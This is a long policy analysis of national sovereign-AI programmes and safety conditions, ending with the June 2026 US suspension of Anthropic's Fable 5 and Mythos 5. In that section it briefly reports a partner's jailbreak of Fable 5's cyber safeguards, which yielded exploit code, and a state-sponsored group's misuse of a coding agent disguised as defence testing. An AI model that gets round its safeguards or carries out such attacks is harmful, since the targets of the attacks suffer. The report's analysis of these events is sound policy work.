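There is a reasonable case for leaving safety to the AI Act, because developers then face the same rules whether they train in a public or a private data centre, and a programme that is already late avoids more paperwork. However, a public funder can ask for things that a general law does not, such as access for independent testers before release, and it has the most influence before it grants computing time. A condition that applied only to the largest or most open projects would add little paperwork for everyone else.

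Some of the tender's money goes to safety tools. EuroHPC JU wants much of the public purchase to be ready-to-use AI services, which make up 50 percent of the initial mix at medium sites and 40 percent at large ones. The description of these services includes guardrails and tools for auditing compliance with the AI Act. These tools could help a town hall without its own AI specialists, though the description sets no standard for how well the guardrails must work.

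Public bodies get free computing time, so public testers could also benefit, and they may not need to wait for a gigafactory. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fit in the memory of about 35 H100s. JUPITER is hundreds of times larger than that. European institutions that want to examine the largest open-weight models are probably limited more by the difficulty of getting time on existing machines than by the lack of larger ones.

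The European Commission also funds safety as a research goal in itself, through a separate programme, Horizon Europe. On 17 November 2026 it opened calls worth €297 million, including €107 million for four AI topics. One of these covers "frontier AI with safety by design", according to the Commission's *Commission launches over €290 million to boost EU tech sovereignty and beyond*. Applications close on 18 March 2027. The safety topic will receive much less than the gigafactories, because it shares the €107 million with robotics, AI adoption in industry and projects for poorer countries.

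Certification of AI models may come later. IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026) reports that the industrial AI blueprint Snabe presented on 30 November lists it as one of four conditions for success, alongside simpler regulation, easier data sharing and targeted finance. Given the other three conditions, certification could be a demanding safety check or mainly a way to reassure customers and speed up sales.

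### France and Mistral

In August 2026, Mistral announced that it would build up to 1 gigawatt of computing capacity in Europe by 2030. The plan is about as large as the whole gigafactory programme, whose seven facilities would need a combined minimum of 930 megawatts after their expansion.

Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* describes a plan in which companies commit to buying capacity for several years. Mistral turns those commitments into "European Compute Units", which the companies can spend on its infrastructure. Their combined demand can support a larger project than any of them could alone. The chief executives of the Dutch chip-making equipment company ASML and the travel technology company Amadeus have endorsed the plan.

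It resembles the EU's guarantee to buy computing time, except that the promised customers are mainly businesses. The French state owns shares in Mistral through Bpifrance, its public investment bank. France has also joined the agreement under which 18 member states will buy time from the gigafactories.

Mistral's target is "up to" one gigawatt by 2030, so it could build much less and still meet it. At the price of an American site, about $38 billion per gigawatt, the full gigawatt would cost far more than the firm public funding for all seven gigafactories. It would give Europe one developer with roughly the power capacity that Colossus 2 had in 2026.

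Mistral lets customers choose whether their data is processed in Europe or the United States, with limited exceptions for subcontractors, and is trialling a premium service with guaranteed uptime. Neither commitment covers how the model behaves.

Mistral has also begun to offer other developers' models, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. A ministry could run it on European machines under a contract with a French supplier, which would address many of the concerns about data and foreign law. Z.ai's training choices would still affect how the model behaves. If something went wrong, the ministry could seek redress from Mistral, but Mistral might know little about why the model behaved as it did. Buyers who want this form of sovereignty should therefore ask Mistral what tests it has run on the models it hosts, including those it did not build.

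### Switzerland's Apertus

Switzerland has gone furthest in disclosure. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained Apertus from scratch with the national supercomputing centre and published the data and methods along with the weights. They wanted others to be able to inspect and reuse the model, and the canton of Ticino has used it in a translation system.

Publishing the training data makes some safety questions easier to answer. Researchers can search the text for private information, or check whether it included benchmark questions that inflated the model's score. When the model repeats a falsehood, they may be able to find the training documents it came from. Open weights alone allow far less of this, because they do not include a record of the training data.

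Disclosure of this kind has limits as a safety measure, because nobody can tell from the training data how readily a model will help with a harmful request. Testers still have to try such requests on the model. Openness also makes it easier to remove safeguards, but the added danger from a model like Apertus is probably small, since anyone with bad intentions can download a stronger open-weight model. The danger would be more serious if a European project published a frontier model in the same way.

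Swiss public institutions did the work themselves, so they could choose to publish it. A government that funds a company has to write disclosure into a contract and enforce it. Mistral's investors would be unlikely to accept as much openness, because rivals could copy the company's most valuable work.

### The United Kingdom

Britain already has a working machine, Isambard-AI, which is enough for university research and for training modest models. On EuroHPC JU's figures, even a medium gigafactory would need three to six times as much power in its opening phase.

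The British government has added a £500 million Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in domestic companies, whereas the EU plans to be a customer of its gigafactories. An investor can ask for safety testing as a condition of funding, and as a shareholder it may learn about problems that a customer would not see. But the state also gains when the company grows, so a strict safety test could cost it money if the test delayed a product. Writing the test into the investment agreement from the start would make it harder to drop later.

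Britain has also planned an open-weight national model for late 2026. It is better placed than most countries to release one safely in one respect, because AISI already has staff who test frontier models. If they tested the model before release, its developers could still fix a serious weakness or withhold the weights, rather than only warn people who had already downloaded it.

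## What have programmes in Asia, the Gulf and Canada built, and on whose terms?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia buy American chips on conditions set by the US government. South Korea makes domestic developers compete for state support, and India subsidises computing time. Canada and Japan support some domestic developers but still rely on foreign models. Of these countries, only South Korea is known to have counted safety when deciding which developers would keep their support, and safety could hardly have changed the result.

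| Design | Countries | What the government provides | Main condition | Safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on a producer state's terms | UAE, Saudi Arabia | Money, land and energy for imported chips | American security rules | None in the published chip terms |
| State contest | South Korea | Chips and data | Developers train their own weights | A small part of the score |
| Subsidised access | India | Cheap computing time | An approved project | No known requirement |
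| Selective fallback | Canada, Japan | Computing funds, some research support | Varies by scheme | Mostly voluntary |

### The UAE's bargain with Washington

The UAE was training large models before it partnered with the United States. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by the Abu Dhabi government, released Falcon 180B, an open-weight model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb as for A.X K1, training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, almost twice as many as SK Telecom used more than two years later.

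The UAE needed American permission as well as money, because from October 2023 American rules required a licence to ship advanced chips there. In May 2025 the two governments announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about five times that of Colossus 2. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, is building it with American partners. According to the Tony Blair Institute, the UAE gets secure access to American frontier computing under the wider partnership and accepts export controls and limits on its collaboration with China. G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024.

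In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided that it met security and reporting requirements. If each chip has the computing power of about 2.7 H100s, as at Colossus 2, the full purchase would provide slightly less computing power than a large EU gigafactory must have after its expansion. But at Colossus 2's rate of power use, 35,000 chips would need only about 60 megawatts, little more than 1 percent of the planned campus's power capacity. Filling the rest depends on many more American approvals, for G42 or for the American companies that operate there.

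The published conditions govern where the chips go and who can use them. Like the EU's screening of gigafactory users, they make it harder for a hostile group to obtain computing power but do not require anyone to test the models that G42 or its customers train. They also make G42 accountable to the Commerce Department, which can refuse the next licence, but do not make it accountable to anyone harmed by a model.

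*Sovereign AI* describes a plan, with Microsoft and the Emirati cloud company Core42, to make the UAE's government the first to be fully "AI-native" by 2027. If the plan succeeds, a dispute over licences could affect ordinary public services as well as research.

The limits on China have not kept Chinese models out, because rules about chips and business partners do little to stop anyone using published weights. The UAE, for example, has used Qwen. Chinese companies also offer an alternative to the American bargain. CSET reports that Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, markets "sovereign" systems to the UAE and Saudi Arabia that combine Chinese models with hardware on the customer's premises. Kazakhstan has accepted a closer partnership, in which, according to CNAS, the Chinese company 01.AI gave direct technical support for Kazakhstan's national model, AlemLLM, reportedly built on a proprietary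 Chinese base.

Saudi Arabia uses a more centralised version of the UAE's design. Its sovereign wealth fund owns HUMAIN, a company that builds data centres and develops Arabic models for regional and global markets. The Commerce Department gave HUMAIN the same 35,000-chip allowance as G42, under similar conditions. Putting the data centres and the models in one state company should make it easier to see who is responsible for a failure, but the Saudi state would have to take action against its own business.

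### What South Korea counts as a domestic model

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched a contest in June 2025 to build a national model with at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. It chose five consortia, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, Upstage and NC AI. The state gives the teams chips and data, and the ministry eliminates some teams after each stage until two remain.

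Teams had to train their own models. Digital Today quotes the ministry's definition of an independent model as one whose developer does everything "from model design to pre-training", which rules out fine-tuning a foreign model. Teams could use open-source designs but had to initialise the weights, discarding any values from someone else's training. The ministry also wanted the state to be able to develop and operate the model in any situation without outside interference.

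Naver Cloud failed this requirement in January 2026, although its benchmark scores were high enough for it to continue. Naver had taken the weights for its model's encoders, the components that turn images and sound into numbers a language model can process, from an existing open model. According to a translated briefing in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that using external encoders was common, but that Naver had kept the weights frozen and not trained them itself. Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small. The evaluation was over by then, and the ministry did not consider the reply.

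The ministry's decision is easier to defend as a way to build expertise than as a way to secure supply. Naver could have kept using the downloaded encoder whatever happened abroad. But a team that borrows a component learns less about building it, and Ryu said teams should not be "free-riding on someone else's training experience". He also promised more specific standards for later stages, including scores that depend on how much of the training a team does itself. Scoring teams this way seems fairer than eliminating a team over one component, if teams know the rules before they start.

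The ministry also eliminated NC AI, which had scored poorly on benchmarks, even though its consortium included ETRI, the country's leading government-funded research institute. That left three teams instead of the planned four. *Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026) reports that none of the eliminated companies wanted to try again, and quotes a start-up official on the burden of forming and running a large consortium. The start-up Motif Technologies became the fourth team.

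### How the Korean teams scored

In August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif, whose model had by far the highest score of the competing models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international benchmark. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) reports the ministry's claim that Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China, which would put it ahead of every Mistral model on this index.

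The ministry at first kept the detailed scores private to avoid harming the companies. It released them on 27 August after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed. *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (Kim, 2026) gives the full results.

| Assessment | Maximum | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG AI Research | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International benchmark | 25 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
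| Korean public benchmark | 15 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| AI start-up chief executives | 15 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Members of the public | 10 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total | 100 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

Most of Motif's deficit came from the user evaluation. Motif objected that people who knew which company had made each model might favour famous brands. This is plausible, since 185 members of the public were comparing a small start-up with some of the country's best-known companies, and a blind test would have settled the question. Ryu attributed the result to Motif's model being less usable and less widely applicable. The expert committee gave 15 of its 35 points for a team's wider impact and contribution plans, so the contest's outcome depended on the companies and their plans as well as their models.

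The ministry had consulted the teams about the criteria and did not start the evaluation until nobody objected. This makes the contest more predictable for the companies being assessed, but also lets them influence what the assessment measures.

### Did safety count in the contest?

Safety was a small part of the scoring. In the first stage, the National Information Society Agency, a public body, ran a benchmark worth 10 points out of 100. It covered mathematics, knowledge, understanding of long texts, reliability and safety, and the agency assessed the last two with South Korea's AI Safety Institute. In the second stage, the benchmark was worth 15 points and covered eight areas, three of which were reliability, safety and "social safety". It is unclear whether the institute took part again.

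The benchmark's eight areas probably did not count equally, since Upstage had the highest raw total but SK Telecom had the highest score after conversion to the 15-point scale. With equal weights, the three areas related to safety would have been worth 5.6 points. Only 0.7 points separated the best team from the worst on the whole benchmark. Motif would have finished last even with a perfect 15, which would have raised its total only to 68.1.

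The outside experts may also have taken safety into account. The ministry said LG's model had earned high marks for reliability and risk management, but did not say how many points this was worth. A minimum safety standard would have done more than either assessment, because a team could not have offset a dangerous weakness with a good business plan. The ministry had set a minimum standard for independence, and it eliminated Naver for not meeting it.

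The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* lists risks that the institute thinks need attention at national level, including models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight. The published scores do not show whether the contest's safety questions tested for either.

Outside the contest, the institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models by August 2026, but none before release, according to the ministry's figures in Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch* (2026). South Korea had no legal or institutional channel for giving the institute a model in advance. The institute had also kept its results private since it opened in November 2024. In June 2026, 이 reported in ZDNet Korea's *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (2026) that it would gradually start to publish them.

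The first Korean model to get a public safety evaluation came from Kakao, which had failed to make the contest's shortlist. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that the ministry published the results in December 2025. *카카오, 인공지능안전연구소와 AI 안전성 평가 체계 구축*, by 심 for the news agency Newspim, reports that Kakao has since signed a voluntary agreement to let the institute test its language models before and after release, and later its AI agents. The company and the institute will decide together how much to publish. So the clearest commitment to testing before release came from a developer outside the contest, even though the ministry had the most influence over the contest's teams.

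### A second Korean programme

The ministry now doubts the contest's design. Its minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said in August that the evaluation system lagged behind global standards, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026). Ryu said models had improved so quickly since Anthropic's Mythos appeared in April that the gap had widened and the ministry had to reconsider the 95 percent target. He asked in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks* which expert could have predicted a year like 2026.

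The contest will continue, with two finalists due in February 2027. A separate frontier programme should start in March with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), if the National Assembly approves the budget. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won of this is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and the remaining 800 billion is for training data. The government will receive equity for its investment, which companies must match with private money.

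Even with the matching money, the programme would have about $7 billion, less than Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. In a November budget speech, President Lee Jae-myung described a sovereign model with the highest performance in the world, according to World Journal's *韓砸35億元拚全球最高效主權AI模型 半導體榮景全民共享*. The ministry's aim of competing with the leading Chinese open-weight models seems much more realistic than Lee's, given the programme's funding.

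If the frontier programme works, it is hard to see what purpose the contest serves. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, said that companies and public bodies would probably choose the frontier model over the national one (The Korea Times, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, 2026). Bae answers that industry also needs models that are cheaper, faster or more specialised. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University agrees that smaller models are useful, but suggests that upgrading the existing ones may be quicker than starting again, and warns against paying twice for the same data.

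The Korean government has not yet signed contracts for the frontier programme, so it could still use them to require developers to give the AI Safety Institute access to models before release. This would not need a new law, and it would cover the Korean models most likely to have dangerous capabilities. The state will be a shareholder, as in Britain's Sovereign AI Unit, so it would do better to set the condition before it invests.

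### India's subsidised computing

India has 11 projects in the CNAS index, more than any other country, and is one of the few places with working programmes for computing, models and data. Its central scheme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of about 10,000 crore rupees ($1.14 billion). The mission pays part of the cost when start-ups, researchers and public bodies rent chips from private data centres. This spreads support more widely than the Korean contest, and the government does not have to pick the best developer early.

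Two models from Indian programmes were shown at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026: one from Sarvam AI, a start-up that develops models for Indian languages, and Param2, from the government-backed BharatGen project. Both efforts depend on foreign infrastructure. CSET finds that Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide much of the cloud infrastructure for Indian AI, and Nvidia and AMD supply the chips.

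*Sovereign AI*, whose two authors work at the consultancy Accenture but wrote in a personal capacity, offers a simple formula for how such spending turns into control over models:

*M* = min{1, 1 − e^(−*ax*) + *θDC*}

Here *M* is a country's control over its models, on a scale from 0 to 1. *x* is direct spending on models, and *a* is how productively the country uses it. *D* and *C* are its capacity in data and computing, also from 0 to 1, and *θ* is how strongly they reinforce each other. Because the formula multiplies data by computing, a country gains most by improving whichever is weaker. If computing is at 0.6 and data at 0.2, raising computing by 0.2 adds 0.04*θ* to *M*, while raising data by 0.2 adds 0.12*θ*.

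These numbers are only an illustration, but the point applies to India, which added four infrastructure programmes in the first half of 2026. Many Indian languages have little written material, so good datasets for them may improve the next Sarvam model more than another cluster would. However, the formula does not include safety.

The same paper argues that India lacks a coordinated way to manage models after release, including updates, corrections for bias and changes in behaviour. This gap bears more directly on safety, because a developer may test a model carefully and then change it several times over the next few months. The mission could make support conditional on repeating the tests after each major update, which would cost far less than the computing.

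India's government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2025. The institute works through a network of universities and research groups and supports research on problems such as deepfakes and bias. Developers can use the resulting tools, but as far as is publicly known, they do not have to pass any test by the institute to receive subsidised computing or release a model.

### Canada and Japan

Canada launched a C$2 billion computing strategy in December 2024. The strategy set aside up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million for commercial data centres and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for computing time. The government also promised up to C$240 million to Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses, so that it could use a new data centre in Canada. CoreWeave, an American company, was to operate the site.

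Cohere gives Canada a domestic supplier for some government and business uses, while most Canadians can keep using American models. Maintaining such a supplier costs less than trying to match the frontier, and it makes sense if officials know in advance which services would switch to Cohere in an emergency. Canada founded an AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, but it announced no requirement that Cohere submit models to the institute in return for the computing funding.

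Japan's economy ministry has subsidised computing for domestic developers since 2024 through GENIAC. Public money has also paid for both training and safety work at LLM-jp, an open project centred on the National Institute of Informatics. *大規模言語モデルにおける安全性の実現* (関根, 2025), a presentation by the researcher Satoshi Sekine, describes 1,800 questions with safe answers, written by hand and partly on topics of particular concern in Japan. The data is published, so any Japanese developer can use it to fine-tune a model. In Sekine's example, an earlier LLM-jp model listed cruel ways to kill someone when asked, but refused after training that included 900 of these examples. One prompt cannot show how well the method works in general.

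Sekine also leads a project to build common safety tests for Japanese models. According to *JAI-Trust* (関根, 2026), about 60 people came to the first meeting in autumn 2025, and Japan's AI Safety Institute took over the project in fiscal year 2026. He argues that developers find it difficult to judge their own models, or may not do so honestly, and that no single organisation's standard would be enough. Common tests would let a ministry compare a GENIAC developer's model with LLM-jp's before buying either.

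The Japanese institute's broad remit includes promoting AI. *AISIの活動紹介* (村上, 2026), a presentation by its director, Akiko Murakami, gives the institute's purpose as making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, by supplying the information and technology that trustworthy AI needs. JAI-Trust fits that purpose well, since it grew out of discussions among developers and researchers who wanted common tests. But a developer that expects a poor result can avoid those tests unless the economy ministry makes them a condition of its subsidies.

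## Can a country be cut off from foreign frontier systems?

Yes, and it has happened. On 12 June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide. America's allies got no more warning than anyone else. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Anthropic's older models kept working throughout, so no country lost American AI altogether. A country can protect its routine services against a repeat for a fairly modest sum, but protecting work that needs the best model is much harder.

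### From 9 June to 1 July

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, and its classifiers (smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation) blocked many cybersecurity requests, including some harmless ones. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

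The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5.21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, late evening in Europe. It required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Sources told Axios that the company had 90 minutes to take the models down (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both down for everyone, including Americans. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, remained available, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted. Businesses that used Fable 5 through another company's cloud platform lost it at the same time, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic as the supplier.

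On 26 June a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, while Fable 5 remained unavailable.

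Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News (2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over when more Glasswing partners, at home and abroad, could use Mythos 5, so some foreign partners seem to have waited for the more capable security tool even after the licence requirement ended.

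### What the two sides said

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public defence of the directive, which is described in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare. Sacks said a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. According to him, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort after it refused.

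The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic confirmed that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. But when Anthropic tested other models, many weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, blocking foreigners from Fable 5 denied them only what they could get elsewhere. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a lot of money at stake.

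Other explanations are less certain. Tech Policy Press mentions reporting that officials feared a China-linked group had accessed Mythos and might copy its abilities, but that account rests on a single source. Existing hostility between the government and Anthropic may also have played a part. The government had already tried to label the company a "supply chain risk", and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. This does not prove a political motive, but it makes the power's future use harder for foreign governments to predict.

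### The safety case for the order

Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same abilities behind safeguards. An official who learned on a Friday that someone had bypassed the safeguards could not know how far the method went, and it could have spread before ordinary rule-making was complete.

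In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The group disguised the attacks as tests of defences and had the model do an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Mayer Brown accepts that fears of use by foreign intelligence services have some factual basis in the public record.

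The order also led Anthropic to train a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the process to be transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

The ban's weak point is that it restricts access by nationality. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, and the Chinese group had used ordinary commercial accounts, which are difficult to sort by nationality. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, calls the ban irrelevant, partly because so much commercial software already has exploitable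 flaws. There is a good case for an emergency power over dangerous releases, but little public evidence to justify using it against these two models and all foreigners.

### How export law reached a running service

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the US Commerce Department controls exports of "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which is how an export order could apply to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

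The department normally consults the public before it adds a control. With an "is informed" letter, it skips this step and tells a particular company that it now needs a licence. HSF Kramer (2026), another law firm, notes that in 2025 the department sent Nvidia such letters about chips for China. Just Security, a legal publication, also says that using a letter is not new, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

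According to Mayer Brown, the letter cited two legal grounds: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against diverting items to military-intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia. Using the second to require licences for Canadians and Germans was a large stretch.

The bigger novelty was to treat use of a model as an export, even though customers of Fable 5 never receive its weights. The department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the underlying technology is not transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

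Rozenshtein separates three things the department might have been trying to control. A control on the weights would fit the law best, but it would affect Anthropic's foreign staff, not ordinary users. A control on dangerous answers is also arguable, because the rules define technology as information "necessary" to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. A ban on all foreign use is the hardest to justify, because the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest. The legal question therefore depends on the same disputed fact as the safety question.

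In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the case for the government, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of capability they exist to govern. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. If the government's reading holds, it could apply to many other AI services that American companies sell abroad.

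### The tiers of 2025

The Biden administration had tried a more systematic approach eighteen months earlier, in its last days. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025, sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential access to advanced chips, countries under an arms embargo got almost none, and all other countries faced caps on the computing power they could import. The framework also imposed the first export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, covering those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

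Allies in the middle tier objected strongly. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, although Mayer Brown describes the move as a policy of not enforcing the framework.

| | Diffusion framework, January 2025 | Directive, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it controlled | Chips, and weights of closed models above a threshold | Two named models, including remote use |
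| Who faced limits | Depended on the country's tier | Every foreign person |
| Criteria | Published | None published |
| Warning | Months before the main duties applied | Reportedly 90 minutes |

A hospital in a middle-tier country could have kept using an American model through its developer's service, because the framework restricted access to the model's weights but not the use of its outputs. The country's government would also have known which restrictions applied to it and could have planned or bargained accordingly. A dependent state may find an unfair published rule easier to live with than an unpredictable order.

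Attempts to make access more orderly have begun. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that some at the G7 tried to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most advanced AI. An executive order of 2 June had already created a voluntary process for reviewing models before release, but HSF Kramer questions how voluntary it is now that the government has used export controls against a company that took part. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems.

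The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require frontier companies to keep the technical ability to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems. Lieu argues that in June the government had no defined risk thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects. A graduated system could spare foreign hospitals a total loss of service. It would also make interruptions easier to order, so allies would want to know, before the bill becomes law, who qualifies for an exemption.

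### Chokepoints and the Galileo precedent

In 2019, before anyone applied the idea to AI, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how global networks such as financial messaging tend to run through a few hubs. As Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the argument, a state with legal power over a hub can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect.

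Frontier AI has both features. A few companies in two countries supply almost everyone, and the June order closed one route. The information side gets less attention. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and US authorities could demand that data under the CLOUD Act. The stricter safety policy therefore gives foreign ministries another reason to worry about confidentiality.

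The theory also predicts that states will look for alternatives once somebody has used a chokepoint. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight, according to the Peterson Institute's *Fable of the Mythos Saga*, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, notes that the embargo conflicts with Washington's own policy of exporting American AI. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says countries may turn to Chinese models instead.

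However, China could also cut off access. It controls exports too, and Woodward and Rogoyski think it might restrict its companies' models if, for example, attackers used them against Chinese interests. Compliance Week, a trade publication, argues that Beijing would need to add little to its existing rules to do so.

The June 2026 cutoff was not a clear case of coercion, though, because the United States asked no country for anything in return for restoring Fable 5, and its dispute was with Anthropic. But it showed that the United States can cut countries off from a frontier system, which may be enough to change what other governments build.

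The history of satellite navigation suggests how countries might respond to the risk of being cut off. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS), and after ending that practice in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, and the combined cost ran to tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from this that assurances between allies are never fully credible.

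The comparison with Galileo works for a fallback but not for a European rival to the best American models. A satellite system that gives accurate positions stays useful for years, whereas a national model on a flat budget falls about half a year further behind the frontier every year, by the rough formula given earlier. To maintain a rival, Europe would have to keep developing new models indefinitely.

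### A hospital network on 12 June

A hypothetical European hospital network used Opus 4.8 to draft discharge letters from doctors' notes, then switched to Fable 5 on its release day. The network also pays a security firm, a Glasswing partner, to search its software for flaws with Mythos 5.

Both services stop late on Friday evening. Doctors write their own letters over the weekend, and on Monday the IT team switches the software back to Opus 4.8, which did the job well enough the week before. For the network, this is a weekend's inconvenience. Its security work suffers more because no other model on the market is as good at finding flaws. That work may stop for weeks or continue with a weaker tool.

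This is the mildest case, since nobody could have come to depend heavily on a three-day-old model. The remedies would be different if the order had covered all of Anthropic's models, or every American model.

| What the hospital had arranged | The actual order | All Anthropic models | All American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Letters resume on Monday with Opus 4.8 | Letters stop until it finds another supplier | Letters stop until it finds a non-American supplier |
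| A contract with a fallback clause | Letters switch to Opus 4.8 almost at once | Compensation at most | Compensation at most |
| An exemption agreed between governments | Both services continue, if Washington honours it | The same | The same |
| A second American supplier | Letters switch to that supplier | Letters switch to that supplier | No help |
| Open weights on domestic machines | Letters continue | Letters continue | Letters continue |

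Only the exemption would have kept Mythos 5 running. The other arrangements protect the letters, which did not need a frontier model.

A contract can require an automatic switch to an older model if a newer one becomes unavailable. This is easy to arrange, and Anthropic already sends requests to Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 blocks them. But a contract cannot oblige Anthropic to break American law, and a promise of 30 days' notice is of little use if the supplier itself gets 90 minutes. Buying through a European reseller would not have helped on 12 June, because the reseller would have lost access too.

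**Assurances between governments.** Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, remedies and exemptions for allies. Preparing a list of exempt organisations beforehand may matter as much as the diplomacy. Anthropic could not sort millions of individuals by nationality, but it could restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. If allied hospitals and power companies had been on such a list before 12 June, the exemption could have taken effect with the order instead of two weeks later.

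An assurance of this kind requires political concessions, such as the limits on cooperation with China that the UAE accepted, and Washington could still suspend it in an emergency. Dependent states have some bargaining power. The Netherlands has ASML, the world leader in chip-making equipment, and American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. Small countries would probably do better to negotiate as a group.

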